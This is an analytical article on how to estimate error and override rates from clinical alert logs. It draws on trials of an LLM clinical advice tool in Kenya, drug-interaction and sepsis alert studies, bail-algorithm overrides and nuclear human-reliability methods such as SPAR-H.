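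The drop in first-time red outputs, from 45% to 35%, suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before the tool flagged them. Changes to the tool's instructions can't easily explain the drop, since the rate in the silent group stayed about the same. Clinicians may have learned, in part, to write notes that avoided red outputs. Those with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller history can prevent a red output even if the patient gets the same care. But first-time red outputs about treatment also fell, which is harder to explain by better note-taking alone.

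This kind of learning changes which alerts remain. Suppose clinicians at a clinic receive 200 red alerts per 1,000 visits about simple omissions, such as missing vital signs, and 250 about harder problems. They fix 90% of the omissions and 40% of the harder problems. After a few months, they have learned to avoid half of the omissions but still fix the same share of each kind of problem when alerted.

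| Per 1,000 visits | Red alerts | Fixed | Acceptance rate | Left in red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 450 | 280 | 62% | 170 |
| After learning | 350 | 190 | 54% | 160 |

The acceptance rate falls by eight percentage points even though clinicians make fewer mistakes and leave fewer problems unfixed. If all the omission alerts were right but only half of the harder ones were, alert precision would also fall, from 72% to 64%. A manager looking at the acceptance rate might suspect alert fatigue and order more training, even though the earlier training had worked.

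At Penda, the left-in-red rate fell proportionally more than the rate of first-time red outputs, so clinicians also seem to have resolved a larger share of their alerts. Any later fall in acceptance would be hard to interpret without both rates.

### How often a red output meant an error

To find out whether the colours tracked the quality of care, 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 visits. They didn't know about AI Consult or which clinicians had used it. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the model's last output for that part of the visit. It combines visits where clinicians saw the output with visits where the tool ran without showing it.

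| Part of the visit | Last output red | Last output yellow | Last output green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Red outputs about treatment were a useful warning, but the physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where such an output remained. Some of those alerts were probably wrong or trivial. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians who left the smallest share of visits in red left none. They may have been excellent clinicians, or may have complied with every alert, including mistaken ones. The colours had no clear relationship with errors in investigations.

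The system also stores green outputs, which most alert logs lack, so reviewers can look for problems that the tool missed. They found a treatment error in about a third of visits where the last treatment output was green.

Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, despite training, worked examples and regular sessions for questions. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error had a κ of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the part of the visit. Roughly half of all visits had treatment errors, so a κ of 0.22 means that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

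Random disagreement among reviewers matters less when researchers compare large groups than when they judge a single response. In visits after the first month, physician reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to AI Consult. This is fairly good evidence that the tool improved the documented decisions, though OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors. Researchers could check far more visits by using models as reviewers, but a model might give better ratings to notes that clinicians had revised in response to a similar model's feedback.

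### A panel review of 1,000 red alerts

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 of whom had access to AI Consult. An independent panel of six Kenyan family physicians, with 10 to 16 years of experience, reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert outputs. For each one, they rated the advice and how far the clinician had followed it, and judged whether the clinician's decision to follow it or not was clinically justified.

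| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel's rating of the advice** | | | | |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **Panel's verdict on the decision** | | | | |
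| Justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |
| **Total** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged 716 (71.6%) of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. In 502 of those 716 cases, the clinicians had followed the advice fully or partly, nearly always partly. They ignored the advice in only 232 cases overall.

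When clinicians didn't follow the advice at all, the panel judged 214 of the 232 decisions (92%) unjustified, whereas in Seoul most overrides were right. The difference may be largely due to the quality of the advice, since most of the Seoul alerts were wrong.

#### Counting partial adherence

The four-cell table used for drug alerts has no place for advice that a clinician partly follows. An analyst who counts "definitely" and "mostly" safe and appropriate advice as right, counts the two unsafe categories as wrong, and leaves out the neutral cases could calculate two very different sets of error rates, depending on whether partly followed advice counts as followed.

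| How partial adherence is counted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptance | 206 of 918 (22%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| As an override | 738 of 918 (80%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |

The panel mostly treated partial adherence as inadequate. It judged 487 instances of partial adherence unjustified. At most 41 of these could have involved neutral or unsafe advice, because clinicians partly followed such advice only 41 times. The panel therefore judged at least 446 of the 532 decisions to partly follow right advice unjustified. The same reasoning across all three levels of adherence implies that the panel rejected between 69% and 77% of clinicians' responses to right advice.

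This is the closest the review comes to a probability of a mistaken override, but it combines omissions of very different importance. Suppose a red alert recommends stopping an unnecessary antibiotic, rechecking the patient's temperature and explaining when to return. One clinician only stops the antibiotic, while another does everything except stop it. Both partly followed the advice, but only the second left the main problem uncorrected. Reviewers could distinguish these cases by scoring each recommendation separately and deciding beforehand which omissions count as errors.

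The estimate for wrong advice is also uncertain because the panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs. Even if these were a random sample and partial adherence counted as acceptance, the true rate of following such advice could plausibly be between about 44% and 73%. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than the GPT-4o version they tested. If so, mistaken acceptances will become harder to study. If only 1% of outputs were unsafe, reviewers would need to read about 4,200 outputs to find 42 unsafe ones.

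#### What the panel could see

Unlike most reviewers of drug alerts, this panel judged decisions to accept advice as well as decisions to reject it. But it reviewed only red alerts, so its findings can't show how often clinicians missed problems the model marked yellow or green, or how they responded to yellow advice.

Reviewers also relied on documentation. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians at Penda completed their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. If a clinician then changed the notes in response to an alert, reviewers might think the clinician had followed the advice, even though it came too late to affect treatment. They might also think a clinician had ignored an alert when the clinician had examined the patient again, found the alert mistaken, and written nothing down. One user complained of still getting red alerts about injections after documenting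 that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

The panel also had advantages that the clinicians lacked. A reviewer can consider an alert without a patient waiting, whereas half of the trial's consultations lasted 11 minutes or less. Reading the model's argument before judging the clinician could also make its recommendation look more obvious than it seemed during the consultation. Two panel members independently reviewed each possible treatment failure without seeing the model's output. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how well the panel agreed about the 1,000 red alerts. Physicians disagreed often enough in the 2025 study that a second panel might have reached a figure noticeably different from 71.6%.

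*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a design that avoids some of these problems. Health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The saved first draft shows what each worker had planned without advice. Physicians who had examined and treated the same patients compared the two versions without knowing which was which. They could notice signs of illness missing from the notes, and laboratory tests provided another check for common conditions. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients.

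### Unjustified decisions and treatment failure

The Kenyan trial also followed patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data were compatible with effects from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

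The AI Consult group had only 102 recorded failures among all its analysed patients, so most of the 716 unjustified decisions can't have led to a recorded failure. Many primary care patients recover even with poor treatment, and some of these decisions may have concerned tests or notes with little immediate effect. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being necessary.

The result doesn't show that ignoring the advice was harmless either. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It compared clinicians with and without access to the tool, rather than patients whose clinicians followed or ignored the same advice. Some harms, such as those from poorly controlled diabetes, would also take much longer than 14 days to appear.

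Patients' behaviour is an even less reliable check. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they received the medicines they felt they needed, whether or not they needed them.

### Following harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing the notes from before the advice with the final version. They counted a change as a response to the model only if it matched something specific in the output. Clinicians made no such change in 62% of visits.

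The reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and the final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of these (58%). The original notes contained safety concerns in 547 visits, and changes prompted by the model fully or partly removed the risk in 118 of these (22%). The safety review concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance.

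The two percentages measure different things, so they may not show this worrying pattern. Reviewers counted harmful advice as adopted if it appeared in the final notes, while beneficial advice had to reduce an existing risk. A later check of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing an unsuitable test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. If the clinician then kept the original plan, the final notes would match the harmful advice even though the advice hadn't changed anything.

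These cases still matter because the tool failed to catch the clinician's mistake and may have made the clinician more confident in it. But they aren't good evidence that clinicians abandon sound plans when a model gives bad advice. To measure that, reviewers would need to count separately the cases in which a clinician changed a safe plan for the worse. Individual reviewers' standards also affected the count, since one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 most serious cases. A second reviewer independently checked only 10% of the visits.

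### Ratings and predicted rejection

Some language-model systems prompt users to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether the advice was right or whether the clinician followed it.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from the earlier version of AI Consult between February and October 2024. Each entry recorded whether the clinician had used the tool, the type of advice requested, the clinic, the date, the number of uses and any rating. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

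During part of the same period, the safety review found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits it sampled. If the rated responses contained harmful advice equally often, clinicians must have given a thumbs-up to more than nine in ten of the harmful ones. The samples were different, and clinicians may have skipped rating advice they disliked, but the high approval rate can't be read as an accuracy rate. It also doesn't show that clinicians acted on the advice, since they often left their notes unchanged.

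Ratings were less favourable at a US academic medical centre, where a language model answers staff questions about patients' records. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers users would give a thumbs-down. Staff rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). After removing follow-up questions and incomplete entries, the researchers had 878 ratings, a third of them thumbs-down.

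A simple statistical model was trained to estimate the risk of rejection from information available before the language model answered: the wording of the question, the user's job, the department and which of two language models would respond. In 19 weeks of later data, it gave a question whose answer was rejected a higher risk score than one whose answer was accepted 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 62% using the wording alone and almost 72% using everything except the wording.

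Knowing the question added almost nothing once the researchers knew who was asking, where they worked and which language model would answer. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained about false information, and another said a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker. The physicians may have noticed errors that the nurse practitioners missed, or the nurse practitioners may have asked questions for which a broad summary was enough. Researchers can't tell which group made more mistakes without checking the answers against the patients' records.

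Rejection probably partly reflects answer quality. Users rejected 47% of answers from the older language model and 26% from the newer one, though different staff may have used them. Unell and colleagues describe rejection as a noisy sign that users found an answer unhelpful, and note that users may reject a correct answer because of its style or lack of context. A thumbs-down doesn't record what the clinician did next, so it isn't an override in the sense used for drug alerts.

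The researchers suggest using the predictions to trigger extra checks or to withhold answers that users would probably reject. At a strict setting, the model flagged 25 questions, 22 of which had answers that users had rejected, but it missed 146 other rejections. At a lenient setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that users had accepted.

Extra checks seem safer than withholding answers from groups that often reject them. If a hospital withheld those answers, its most careful readers could miss correct information while people who rarely complain kept getting wrong answers.

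## Experiments that vary the alert or the clinician

A clinician who accepts an alert might have done the same without it. A chart review can show whether the response was right, but not what would have happened without the alert. To find that out, researchers need similar cases in which clinicians saw no alert, or similar cases handled by a different clinician.

### Acceptance and changed behaviour

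Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 drug orders as risky. It shows the doctor an alert for a random 500 and hides the alert for the other 500. Reviewers then judge all 1,000 alerts and find that 100 in each group were right.

| | Alert shown | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Orders changed | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) |
| Changed, among the 100 where the alert was right | 70 | 40 |
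| Changed, among the 400 where the alert was wrong | 80 | 60 |

The log shows an acceptance rate of 30%, but doctors changed 20% of orders even when they saw no alert, perhaps because a pharmacist called or they noticed the problem themselves. For every 500 orders, the alert therefore added only about 50 changes to the 100 that would have happened anyway.

The reviewers' verdicts show whether those extra changes were good. Doctors missed 30% of the real problems with the alert and 60% without it, so the alert halved the misses. In the log, they also appear to have followed 20% of the wrong alerts, but they changed 15% of the same kind of orders when they saw no alert. The alert therefore misled them in about 5% of these cases, a quarter of the apparent rate in the log.

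Researchers can randomise single alerts, clinicians or whole wards. If they randomise single alerts, a doctor who sees a warning on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when the alert is withheld, and the alert will seem less useful than it is. Clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya seemed to learn from earlier alerts in this way. Randomising clinicians or wards reduces the problem, but it leaves fewer units to compare, and patients may still move between them.

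### Two trials of drug-interaction alerts

From August 2006 to February 2007, a trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to different alerts about combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes warfarin more likely to cause bleeding. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, one group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order, which the researchers called a nearly hard stop. The control group saw an ordinary pop-up that was easy to override.

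The desired response to an alert was not to reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2%) and 20 of 148 ordinary alerts (13.5%). At the ordinary rate, they would have done so for about 26 of the 194 hard-stop alerts, so the hard stop accounts for roughly 85 of the 111 desired responses.

Clinicians reordered the drug after 42.8% of alerts, down from 86.5%, although they came from the same hospitals and the warning concerned the same two drugs. If every alert had been right, those percentages would be the probabilities of a mistaken override. An error probability taken from an alert log therefore applies to a particular alert design as well as to the people who used it.

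Some alerts were wrong for the patient. Penn Medicine, the university health system, says its review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had treatment delayed, though none came to harm. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial's main measure counts withholding the drug as a success for every patient, including any who needed both drugs at once. It would also count a clinician who reordered the drug after 11 minutes as having complied. Park and colleagues found that physicians in Seoul often reissued a dropped order within 48 hours.

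Park and colleagues also cite a trial that changed the information in the alert but not the effort needed to override it. Over six months, 1,029 outpatient physicians received alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Some saw the standard alert, and others saw a version that included the patient's latest results for potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Patients counted as high-risk if either result was already raised.

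| Share of alerts followed | Standard alert | Alert with test results |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Other patients | 18.6% | 14.6% |

Physicians who saw the standard alert followed it about as often for high-risk patients as for other patients. If alerts about high-risk patients were more often right, this pattern is consistent with physicians ignoring the alert's content, in which case *m* would equal 1 − *f*.

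Adding the test results to the alerts made no significant difference to adherence for high-risk patients, and physicians followed significantly fewer alerts for the others. The researchers correctly concluded that adding the results hadn't improved adherence, but lower adherence for patients with normal results may have been an improvement, since many of those alerts were probably unnecessary. The high-risk result is more worrying, because physicians were not significantly more likely to follow the warning when they saw a raised potassium level beside it. Some of those patients may have needed both drugs, though, and the adherence figures can't show how many.

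Trials like these depend on the alert and the log working properly. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot from 2022 and 2023 that randomised prescribers to alerts about newer blood thinners. Incomplete patient data made 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6%) false, two scenarios had design or execution errors, and the team had trouble capturing the alert data.

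### A sepsis alert that ran silently on some wards

SCREEN, a trial published in 2025, had a silent group like the one in the invented example. It covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert fired when a patient had warning signs in at least two of three measures (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state) within 12 hours. All the wards began with silent alerts and then switched to visible ones in a random order.

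An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews gives these figures for patients who triggered an alert:

| | Alert shown (4,299 patients) | Alert silent (5,394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician acknowledged the alert | 72.3% | 12.7% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

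Flagged patients received new antibiotics in 81% of cases on the live wards and 72% when the alert was silent. An analyst with only the log from the live wards would see only the first figure and might conclude that doctors nearly always acted on the alert. Acknowledgement is an even worse guide to the alert's effect, since physicians acknowledged it for 72% of patients, while the treatments in the table became more common by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

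Some physicians in the silent group acknowledged alerts too, probably because patients moved between wards or stayed through a changeover. That would make the alert's effect look smaller.

The treatment figures also need some caution because wards switched from silent to visible alerts over time, so the two groups came from different stages of the pandemic. On live wards, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on silent wards. Alerts were triggered in 14.6% of admissions on live wards and 17.6% on silent ones, so the flagged patients may not have been equally ill.

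The same problem affects the result for deaths. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Critical Care Reviews points out that this benefit depends heavily on the statistical model. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, were more common with visible alerts, but new drug-resistant organisms were less common.

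SCREEN avoids one weakness of the TREWS comparison, in which clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. It estimates the average effect of showing alerts on a ward, but not the effect of a particular doctor dismissing one, because dismissals weren't randomised.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two other randomised trials that compared sepsis alerts with standard care. In a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, and 60.1% when they didn't. The alert seems to have sped up treatment for about a fifth of the 40% or so who would otherwise have waited longer. The other trial combined a warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist and cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, but its result doesn't separate the doctor's response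 from the pharmacist's. Both results cover only patients with sepsis, so they don't show how often staff treated a false alarm.

### Inferring acceptance from people who saw no advice

A comparison group can also help estimate how often people change their minds because of advice, even if nobody recorded what they thought beforehand. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with experiments in which some people judged a case alone and others judged the same case with an AI's recommendation. If *D*₀ is the share of the first group who disagreed with the AI, and *D*₁ the share of the second, then for each case

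acceptance = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) / *D*₀

If 40% of people disagree with the AI when working alone and 30% still disagree after seeing its advice, disagreement has fallen by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so acceptance is 25%.

The formula works if the two groups are alike and nobody moves away from the AI's answer after seeing it. If 15 people in 100 switch to the AI's answer and 5 switch away from it, the formula gives only the net change of 10. Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, because there was nobody left to persuade. This pulls the average down. They also set it to zero when the advised group moved away from the AI, which can push the average up. If useless advice produced random changes of +12.5% in half the cases and −12.5% in the other half, replacing the negative values with zero would give an average acceptance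 of about 6% instead of zero.

The researchers needed this method for four of their ten datasets, which were about online reviews and news headlines. In the other six, which included skin cancer and colonoscopy, the same people answered with and without advice, so changes were directly visible. Some of these changes may still not have been due to the advice, because doctors don't always give the same answer twice, and the colonoscopy specialists gave their two answers at least two weeks apart.

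Across all ten datasets, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Share of all cases | Cases where the person first disagreed | Advice adopted after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 77% | 21% | 34% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 13% | 20% |

Assuming nobody who initially agreed with the AI changed their mind, people's final answers matched the AI's in about 76% of cases, but the advice changed their answer in only about 10%. A log that recorded only final answers would show an acceptance rate of about 76%.

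The choice of denominator matters just as much for errors. People rejected correct advice in 66% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, but in only 18% of all the cases where the AI was right. They adopted wrong advice in 20% of disagreements, but their final answer matched it in about 55% of all the cases where the AI was wrong, mostly because they had already made the same mistake alone. Even with perfect verdicts, an alert log normally supports only the rates over all cases, because it doesn't record the clinician's first opinion.

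Berger and colleagues separate the ability to recognise good advice from a general willingness to take it. They use two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of right advice that people adopt, *F* is the share of wrong advice they adopt, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people can't tell right advice from wrong. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice whatever its quality. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people distinguished right advice from wrong only weakly and were fairly reluctant to change their minds. A hard stop could lower *c* without improving *d′*, because it makes all overrides harder, including the correct ones.

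### Similar cases that reach different people

Ordinary work sometimes produces something close to a randomised trial. If a rota decides which judge hears a case, judges who work the same shifts will see similar defendants on average, so differences in their results should come from the judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to study overrides in a large US city where an algorithm recommends to bail judges whether to release or detain each defendant. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

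The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Their one legal aim is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). A judge may override because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she prefers to detain more people in general. To control for the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants.

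Some of the data for that comparison don't exist, because detained defendants can't miss court. The rota helps to estimate what is missing. For example, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% might see misconduct in 12% of those released, while judges who release 90% might see it in 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. The researchers repeated this at many risk scores to match each judge's release rate.

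The researchers found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. This result depended on the rota. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could only have concluded that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

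The method measures the combined effect of a judge's overrides and can't label any single override as a mistake. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on, so the firm findings are about the group. Those findings assume that the line continues straight enough to 100% and that judges care only about misconduct. The results held up when the researchers extended the line in other ways and used other definitions of misconduct.

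Angelova and colleagues cite a medical study on the same question of skill and preference. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) compared radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia and received similar patients. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia more readily should have missed fewer cases. Instead they tended to miss more, which is hard to explain unless some were worse at reading the images. The study uses a statistical model to separate skill from caution, so its estimates depend on the model's assumptions as well as on how patients were assigned. It concerns diagnosis without automated advice, but the same lesson applies to alerts. A clinician with a low override rate may be less skilled than a colleague with a high one, and may both override more correct alerts and follow more wrong ones.

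People may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and Albright suggests that they changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A doctor could likewise accept an alert because having ignored it would be awkward if something went wrong.

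Hospital alert logs rarely allow this kind of analysis. Patients don't reach doctors at random, since rheumatologists and emergency doctors see different people, and senior doctors may take the sickest patients. An emergency department that assigns patients by rota comes closer to random assignment. Doctors also have several legitimate aims, such as controlling pain, avoiding side effects and respecting what the patient wants, so no single outcome shows whether an override was right. Pharmacists and nurses may correct the order, so the outcome also depends partly on what they do.

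High override rates create another difficulty. The bail judges released 83% of defendants, so the researchers had to extrapolate only a short way to 100%. Where doctors override 95% of alerts, a hospital can observe what happens to patients after an override but has very little data on what happens when doctors follow the advice. Sample size is also a problem, because the judges had about 600 cases each, while a doctor may see few alerts of any one type.

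### Orders that clinicians correct themselves

Hospital logs come close to confirming one kind of error. A doctor with two charts open may order a drug for the wrong patient, notice, cancel the order and place it again for the right one. The retract-and-reorder measure searches order logs for this sequence. Adelman (2022) explains in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* that an order a clinician quickly withdraws probably contained an error, and that whatever changed in the next order shows what the error was.

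In 2010, researchers tested the original measure by asking clinicians what had happened, and confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, a precision of 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Adelman's team later extended the method to orders that a clinician cancels within 30 minutes and then re-enters with one detail changed, for the same patient, within the next 10 minutes. They phoned clinicians within six hours, and two researchers classified each event. A change made because of new clinical information, for instance, counted as a false alarm. Precision was 76.7% for wrong doses, 85.2% for wrong routes (such as oral instead of intravenous) and 87.3% for wrong frequencies.

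An analyst who knows the measure's precision can calculate an error rate from the log. Adelman reports 85 to 88 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders in hospital settings. If 76.2% of these were real errors, clinicians made and corrected about 65 to 67 wrong-patient errors per 100,000 orders, or roughly 0.0007 per order. The true error rate is higher because the measure misses wrong-patient orders that nobody noticed or that someone else corrected. It still finds far more errors than voluntary reporting, which had found an average of nine per hospital per year.

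Override logs have no equivalent because a mistaken override seldom leads to a quick correction. A doctor who overrides a correct warning usually meant to prescribe the drug, and nothing on the screen shows that this was a mistake. By contrast, a doctor who accidentally orders a drug for the wrong patient may see the wrong name on the screen a moment later.

An analyst could search for overrides that the same doctor reversed within half an hour, and phone a sample of those doctors to ask why. This would find some slips, such as clicking "continue" too fast, but it would miss doctors who never read the warning or who misjudged the risk, since they would have no reason to reverse the override. The repeat orders in Seoul may include some corrections of mistaken acceptances, but an analyst can't identify them from the order log.

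## Turning a log into a human error probability

Reliability analysts usually start with a general error rate for a type of task and adjust it for working conditions. To get such a rate from an alert log, someone has to judge whether each response in a sample was correct. A few hundred reviews are enough for a rough estimate if they cover both acceptances and overrides.

### Base rates and multipliers

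SPAR-H, one of the simpler examples, is a method for estimating how often nuclear plant crews make errors. It multiplies a preset error rate by factors that describe the working conditions (Boring and Blackman). *SPAR-H*, an online summary of the method, gives the preset rate as 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for action (carrying out a known procedure). The eight factors include available time, stress and complexity. Each equals 1 under normal conditions and rises as conditions get worse, and some can fall below 1 when conditions are unusually good.

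Suppose a diagnosis task has a base rate of 0.01, and an analyst decides that time pressure makes errors ten times as likely and complexity makes them twice as likely. The human error probability is then 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. With worse conditions, simple multiplication can give an impossible answer. If the factors multiply to 200, the result is 2, or 200%. SPAR-H therefore uses a correction when three or more factors are adverse. With *h* for the base rate and *M* for the product of the factors,

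human error probability = *hM* / [*h*(*M* − 1) + 1]

This multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result stays below 1. For *h* = 0.01 and *M* = 200, it gives 67%.

A guide for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the calculation into five steps. The analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates the factors, calculates the probability, allows for dependence between errors, and applies a minimum value. Dependence matters for alerts because they often repeat. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning at 9am will probably dismiss it again at 10am, so the second dismissal adds little information about how often doctors make this mistake.

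Responding to the clarithromycin warning is mostly a diagnosis task, because the hard part is deciding whether the patient is at risk. SPAR-H would start with an error probability of 1%, but reviewers in Seoul judged that physicians had overridden 54% of the correct alerts in their sample. The two figures describe different people and different standards of error, and the Seoul sample was small. Still, the gap is large enough that an analyst shouldn't assume a rate meant for reactor crews applies to doctors who expect most warnings to be false.

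### What a simulator records

To replace a preset rate with an observed one, an analyst needs a clearly defined task, the correct response, the number of chances people had to get it right, and the conditions on each occasion. Nuclear training simulators can provide all of these because the trainers write the scenario. If they simulate a leaking pipe, they know which valve the crew should close and by when.

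The NRC built the SACADA database to collect such records. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* explains that poor data had limited the quality of error estimates, and that the NRC worked with the operator of a Texas nuclear plant to make the tool suitable for routine crew training. By March 2018 the database held 26,153 records, each of a crew performing one step in a scenario. The crew's performance was unsatisfactory in 209 of them (0.8%).

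A Korean project, HuREX, also draws on simulator training. For each type of unsafe act, it divides the number of acts by the number of opportunities to commit them. Its researchers record about 50 conditions that might affect performance, and other experts check each error the researchers identify. Between January 2017 and June 2019, the project collected 44,585 data points from simulators of one reactor design.

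Simulators provide the correct answers that alert logs lack, but far fewer opportunities for error. The Riyadh hospitals logged 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years, while in the SACADA data an average of 12 crews performed each of 2,155 steps. More than 2,000 of those steps had no failures. Even if all 12 crews succeed at a step, its true error probability could be as high as about 22%. Analysts have to pool different steps to get a useful estimate, and the pooled rate may not describe any one of them well.

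Crews in a simulator also know that someone is testing them and that something is about to go wrong. Doctors at work see the same alert day after day, and it is usually wrong. Alert logs therefore have an advantage over simulator data for studying how people respond to frequent, unreliable advice.

### Has anyone used alert logs this way?

Published reliability analyses that derive an error probability from alert logs are hard to find, and there may be none. Medical researchers have calculated the components, such as the share of overrides that were inappropriate, but usually to improve the alerts, so they had no reason to report them in a form a reliability analyst could use.

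The closest work applies a safety method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Thomas, Kim and colleagues examined the department's health software in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (2025) and presented a related case study in *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (2026). They wanted to find weaknesses in the software and its clinical setting before anyone was harmed. STPA traces how unsafe actions could arise, for example from missing information or conflicting instructions. It doesn't estimate how often they occur, so it doesn't use override rates, but it could help an analyst decide which conditions to record.

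Reliability analysts could probably use good alert data. The report behind IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, already draws on records of human performance at work outside the nuclear industry. The NRC also asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier simulator studies to see how automation, self-checking and checking by colleagues affect errors. Responding to an alert involves both automation and checking, although here the software checks a clinician's order and the clinician then checks the resulting advice.

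### An estimate from 10,000 alerts

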